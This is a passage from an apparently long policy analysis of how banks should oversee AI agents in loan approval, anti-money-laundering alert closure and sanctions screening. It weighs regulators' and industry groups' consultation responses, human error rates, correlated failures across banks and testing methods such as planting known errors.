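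The bank may want to keep its T2 grade without hiring more officers, and it can do so by planting errors that anyone would notice. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that banks and vendors will prefer favourable grades. The validation team, not the business unit that benefits from the agent, should therefore choose the errors and base them on mistakes the agent has made.

Testing officers with planted errors can easily be unfair to them. If one officer catches 12 of 20 errors and a colleague catches 16, the difference may well be chance, which would be weak grounds for disciplining the first. A low score may also reflect the bank's decision to give an officer 120 files a day. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. At a minimum, a bank should tell officers that it plants errors, show them what they missed and look at workload before blaming anyone.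 If the whole team misses the same error, the file or the screen probably needs to change.

Stronger incentives can improve officers' reviews in some ways and worsen them in others. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to count the quality of approved loans explicitly in its officers' evaluations. Chen and colleagues found that officers then made better use of what they learned in meetings, and that personal ties and sales pressure did less damage. But fatigue and distrust of the AI reduced officers' contribution more than before. An officer who expects blame for every missed error might similarly start rejecting good recommendations.

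Nobody has established which numbers distinguish real review from reflexive approval. Hsu and colleagues list this as an open question and expect the minimum standard to differ by field. A 30-second approval may be adequate for a sanctions hit on a man who is clearly 40 years too old, but not for a $150,000 loan. They also don't know whether how well people catch planted errors predicts how they respond to unusual cases in real work. A bank can start to find out by having a second officer recheck a random sample of approved files, then checking whether the officers who missed the most planted errors also missed the most real ones.

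## Should agents be allowed to make some of these decisions?

Agents should be allowed to make some of these decisions, within limits. An agent could reasonably approve small loans that meet a fixed policy, because the bank will find out within months whether the borrowers are repaying. The case for letting it refuse loans or close money-laundering alerts is much weaker, since the bank may never learn of a mistake. An ordinary rule can often clear obviously false sanctions hits without an agent.

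If officers approve whatever an agent proposes, a bank can try to restore real review, or it can give the agent formal authority and supervise it another way. The FSB (2026) received more than 120 responses to its June consultation on AI, and several discuss this choice. Few came from groups representing customers, and many came from companies that sell AI tools or controls.

### Three positions

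Amalgamated Bank wants people to decide every outcome, at least in financial crime. The US bank is helping to pilot an agent from the software company FIS and Anthropic, and has said its investigators will keep authority over decisions such as whether to file a suspicious activity report. This account comes from *Response to Consultation*, a submission by the technology vendor GOLDAi.

*Response to Consultation*, by the public-interest group Finance Watch, makes a more general argument for keeping people in charge. It argues that financial regulation depends on establishing cause and effect in each case, while AI models find correlations across many cases. On this view, a bank that refuses a baker a loan should be able to point to something in his own finances, not just to the fact that similar borrowers often default. But credit scores also rest on correlations, and lenders have used them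 for decades. Finance Watch asks for binding standards rather than for an officer to review every file.

In its *Response to Consultation*, the US advocacy group Better Markets calls for a strong presumption against full autonomy when agents handle customers' money or make legally consequential decisions about consumers. The bank would have to justify any exception. Better Markets' best argument is that much of the harm from a bad decision falls on people outside the bank, so the bank has less reason to prevent it. Allowing exceptions brings its position close to the view that an agent's authority should depend on the risk.

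The FSB took that middle position in its final guidance, which says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also warned that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. It dropped a suggestion in its draft that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", a phrase to which GFMA (2026), a trade body for large financial firms, had objected. GFMA also wants supervisors to judge human oversight by whether it works, not by whether a review step exists on paper.

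The American Bankers Association, a US trade body, argues in its *ABA Comment Letter to the Financial Stability Board* (2026) that an identifiable person should own an AI system and answer for its decisions, but that oversight of those decisions needn't always happen in real time. In its own examples from community banks, however, agents sort loan files and fraud alerts, and employees make the decisions. Devin, an individual respondent, would require much stronger proof for AI-assisted credit and compliance decisions than for administrative work.

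Certavixx Technologies, a technology company with an interest in how banks buy controls, gives the clearest explanation of the middle position. Its *Response to Consultation* imagines one language model in three jobs: drafting research summaries, recommending credit decisions to an underwriter, and making payments. The possible harm is very different in each, so the controls should depend on how much authority the bank has delegated. Certavixx also argues that good results elsewhere can't make up for some failures, such as an emergency stop that nobody has tested.

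Others would let systems decide more cases while people supervise the whole. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global association of financial firms, accepts that people must remain responsible but disputes that every form of oversight has to be human, particularly for lower-risk uses. It expects that AI may eventually be better than people at watching for rare events, a task in which human attention fades. In the IIF's survey for the first half of 2026, 81% of firms used AI to help govern their AI models, but this doesn't show that the practice works.

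GOLDAi proposes a stricter version, in which the agent may only suggest an action. A separate set of rules, which people write and maintain, then permits the action, forbids it or refers it to a person. GOLDAi's founder discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent, and her paper gives no results comparing this design with others. The design also doesn't prevent wrong decisions when the agent gets the facts wrong. A rule that refuses loans when payments exceed 50% of available cash would have refused the bakery's application, because the agent had counted the bakery's van loan twice.

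National supervisors have been less definite. According to GOLDAi, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on existing risk frameworks and that supervisors should consider whether they were fit for the future. In the UK, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and its testing programmes with firms.

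### What changes when an agent replaces a fixed model?

Banks have long let software approve credit cards and block card payments without human review. If a fraud model wrongly stops a purchase, the customer can confirm it by text message and try again. If the model lets a fraudulent purchase through, the customer usually complains when the statement arrives. The bank therefore usually learns of the model's mistakes soon enough to correct it.

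A bank learns much less from its credit and AML decisions than from blocking cards. A refused applicant never gets the chance to show that he would have repaid, and a wrongly closed alert may never come to light. These gaps would exist with a fixed model too, so the long success of card blocking is a poor argument for letting any software close alerts.

An agent can also be harder to check for bias than a fixed credit model. A fixed model uses the same variables for every applicant, so a validator can list them and test what each one does. Better Markets cites a student-loan lender that paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. The lender's model used the default rate at each applicant's college, which counted against Black and Hispanic applicants. An investigator could find that variable and remove it. An agent might be influenced by the applicant's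 college in two memos but mention it in only one.

An agent's flexibility is also the reason to use one. It can read a letter explaining that a bakery takes some payments through a second bank, a detail a fixed model would miss. A bank can keep much of that benefit by having the agent extract the figures and a fixed rule or score make the decision. Validators can then test the two parts separately, and the same figures will always produce the same result.

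Even well-established automation doesn't make lending fair. Better Markets describes a lending platform that makes over 90% of its loans without human involvement. An independent monitor found "statistically and practically significant" gaps in approval rates for Black applicants, and the firm declined to adopt a less discriminatory model. But people discriminate too, as the bankers in the European Commission's experiment did when they saw biased advice. Fifty loan officers could easily produce a similar gap, and it would be harder to trace because each decides differently.

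### How often do people get it wrong?

The American Bankers Association fairly points out that an imperfect AI system may still be more consistent than a group of employees, but it gives no error rates for either. Consistency also has a drawback, because a system that is wrong about one kind of customer will be wrong about every customer of that kind.

The best comparison with humans comes from lending. In the car-loan experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, an underwriting algorithm earned higher profits and had fewer defaults than human underwriters, but it wasn't an agent. In the experiment on investment advice, language models endorsed far fewer risky investments than human advisers did, but rejected many more safe ones. Whether the models' mistakes were worse than the advisers' depends on how much each kind of mistake costs.

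There is no comparable figure for alerts or sanctions hits. The tests by Smith and colleagues and by Torres and colleagues measured how well models did, not how often analysts are wrong.

A bank could measure its officers' error rate by giving the same 200 old files to two officers, without the agent's memo. If they reach different decisions on 24 files, at least 24 of their 400 decisions are wrong, so their average error rate is at least 6%. The true rate may be higher, because both officers can make the same mistake. Adding files with known answers would catch some of these shared mistakes. The agent should then work through the same files, so that the bank compares it with its actual officers rather than with perfect ones.

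### Delay, frozen accounts and missed crime

Human review also harms people. A false sanctions hit can hold up a supplier's payment for days, and an investigator with a backlog may leave an innocent customer's account frozen over a weekend. The IIF adds that criminals face no rules on how they use AI, so limits on banks' use of it can give criminals an advantage.

How these costs compare depends on whose losses the bank counts. In the earlier example, an agent escalated 1,000 of 10,000 alerts and closed the other 9,000, including 10 suspicious cases. An officer who catches 90% of suspicious cases would have found nine of those. If each review takes 20 minutes and costs $20, reading all 9,000 would cost $180,000, or $20,000 for each extra case found.

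If a missed case costs the bank $3,000, as in the example on expected harm, the nine cases cost it $27,000 and delegation looks like a bargain. But if each one also costs fraud victims $27,000, the total is $270,000, and the bank should have paid for the reviews. These invented numbers illustrate Better Markets' point about incentives. A bank could calculate its own costs correctly and still delegate too much.

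The calculation changes again if the bank reassigns its staff. Reading 9,000 alerts takes 3,000 hours, and investigators who spent that time on complex cases might well find more than nine additional ones. If the bank cuts the jobs instead, nothing offsets the missed cases.

Complaints are a bad guide to the right balance between wrongly closing alerts and wrongly freezing accounts. A customer with a frozen account calls the same day, while a fraud victim may never learn which banks the money passed through. Penalties for missed reports push banks the other way, towards freezing and reporting too much. A bank should therefore set a separate limit for each type of error before it delegates any decisions to agents, and have someone outside the business unit check both.

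### Would every bank make the same mistake?

A launderer might move money through three banks, each of which misses 5% of suspicious alerts. If the banks' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss him is one in 8,000. If all three use the same agent and it fails on the same cases, the chance is one in 20. At real banks, the chance would be somewhere in between, because their data, instructions and customers differ.

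Credit has a similar problem. A borrower whom one bank wrongly refuses can normally try another, but this helps less if both banks' agents misread his accounts in the same way.

According to Nagaraj and Lee, the only remedies for a fault in a shared model are to prevent the harmful action or reduce dependence on the model. A widely used model also attracts attackers, because their reward can grow with the number of banks using it while the effort needed to find a weakness stays the same. Each bank will tend to spend too little on prevention because other banks receive part of the benefit. These conclusions come from mathematical models with illustrative numbers, so they don't show how large the effect is.

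GFMA accepts that correlated model failures could be a risk during market stress. It argues that authorities should treat dependence on a few AI providers as a risk to the whole system, since individual firms often have little bargaining power. Better Markets also wants supervisors to monitor which models firms share. Both groups are probably right that no bank can see this risk from its own records. But a bank can check a sample of its agent's decisions with another supplier's model, or with officers who haven't seen the agent's conclusion.

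### What the law would still prevent

None of the four decisions below is completely off limits to software, but each comes with restrictions:

| Decision | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a small loan | No required reviewer | Automation allowed with safeguards; stricter rules for sensitive data | Probably needs an exception under GDPR Article 22 if the borrower is an individual |
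| Decline a small loan | No refusal without accurate, specific reasons | An individual must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Needs an Article 22 exception for an individual |
| Close a low-risk AML alert | No express ban; the bank remains responsible for missed reports | Software can't replace the nominated officer once staff report a suspicion | From July 2027, no reducing due diligence at the same time without a person (Article 76) |
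| Clear an obvious false sanctions hit | No express ban; liability without fault | No express ban; civil liability without fault | From July 2027, Article 76 may require a person for some customer hits |

EU lenders will also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027 if they use AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness.

### Approving a small loan within policy

Small-loan approval is the best candidate for a decision that agents could make. The bank could limit the agent to loans of up to $10,000. The agent would read the documents and supply the figures, and a fixed rule would check the credit score and the share of income that would go to payments. Any application outside the rule would go to an officer.

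Before delegating decisions, the bank should run the agent alongside its officers for several months. Officers would decide without seeing the agent's decisions, and the bank would then examine every loan that the agent would have approved but the officer refused. Most defaults take longer than a few months to appear, so the bank should also cap the total the agent can approve at first. At 20 loans a day, a fault that lasted five working days would affect at most $1 million of lending, and many of those borrowers would still repay.

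A mistaken approval can also hurt the borrower. Better Markets warns that instant approval makes it easy to give people credit they can't afford. Besides profitability, the bank should therefore track how many borrowers fall behind or borrow again to make their payments. The agent's authority should end automatically if those numbers pass a set limit, if a weekly check finds too many wrong figures, or if the supplier changes the model.

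### Declining a small loan

A refusal does the bank little harm but can do the applicant a lot. Appeals reveal only some of the mistakes, because many people will assume that the bank was right or go elsewhere. If an agent refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and one in ten of those 50 appeals, the bank will hear from five.

A random check is more informative. If an officer who hasn't seen the agent's conclusions reviews 100 of the 1,000 refusals, chosen at random, she should also find about five mistakes, assuming she recognises them all. Because the sample is random, the bank can estimate that there are roughly 50 mistakes in total. The bank should also let some applicants near the threshold borrow small amounts, since their repayments are the only direct evidence of whether the threshold is too strict.

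Even if the agent's results are good, the bank could let it approve or refer applications but never refuse them. Most straightforward applicants would still get a fast answer, and an officer would give her own reasons for each refusal. But referred applicants would wait longer. If the agent refers women or members of an ethnic minority more often, the delay itself is unequal treatment, so the bank needs to compare referral rates as well as final decisions.

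If a lender automates refusals, it should search for similar cases after each successful appeal, because an agent that counted one van loan twice has probably made the same mistake with other borrowers.

### Closing a low-risk AML alert

Here the agent decides which cases no person will review, so "low-risk" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. Repeat alerts that an officer has already explained would be a sensible starting point. For example, a restaurant's takings might trigger the same alert every December. The agent could close the alert if the amounts stay within the range the officer approved and the money goes to the same places. A new beneficiary, a different pattern or an earlier suspicious activity report would send the alert to a person.

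The bank would have to run the agent in parallel with officers who don't see its memo, then keep checking a random sample for as long as the agent has this authority. If the agent misses even one case in a sample of 300, the bank should suspend automatic closure for that kind of alert until investigators know why, although one miss wouldn't prove that the agent was unreliable.

Withdrawing an agent's authority is hard because someone or something else must then do its work. The IIF calls it unrealistic to expect firms to continue high-volume automated work by hand, because they don't keep the staff in reserve. The 9,000 alerts in the example would need 20 full-time analysts, each working 150 hours a month. If the bank no longer employs them, switching off the agent creates a backlog while suspicious accounts stay open. The bank should therefore delegate no more alerts than it could handle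 some other way, such as with borrowed staff, an older version of the agent or simpler rules.

### Clearing an obvious false sanctions hit

If only average costs mattered, an agent might qualify to make some of these decisions. In the earlier screening example, about one hit in 1,000 was a true match. The models in Huyut's study cleared roughly 2% of listed people by mistake, so an agent with that record would wrongly clear one hit in 50,000. If each human review costs £16, including the cost of the customer's delay, the agent would save £800,000 in reviews for each mistake, compared with Bank of Scotland's fine of £320,000 before its discount.

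No bank should delegate on that basis. Fines can be far larger, as GVA Capital's was, and a payment that violates sanctions is illegal even if the expected fine is less than the cost of checking. A bank that had calculated how many violations it could afford would also struggle to convince an enforcement agency that it took compliance seriously.

Obvious cases rarely need a language model. A bank could use a simple date rule like Huyut's to clear hits where reliable birth dates plainly conflict, and have the agent prepare the rest for an officer.

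If the bank wants the agent to clear some of the remaining hits, it should first test the agent on hundreds of listed people with altered spellings, swapped dates and missing details. Random checks of live hits would take far too long to reveal mistakes, since almost none are true matches. The bank should continue the tests after launch, with the payment system blocking any planted case that the agent clears. If the agent wrongly clears even one case, officers should take over all such hits, because stopping the agent here mostly causes delay.
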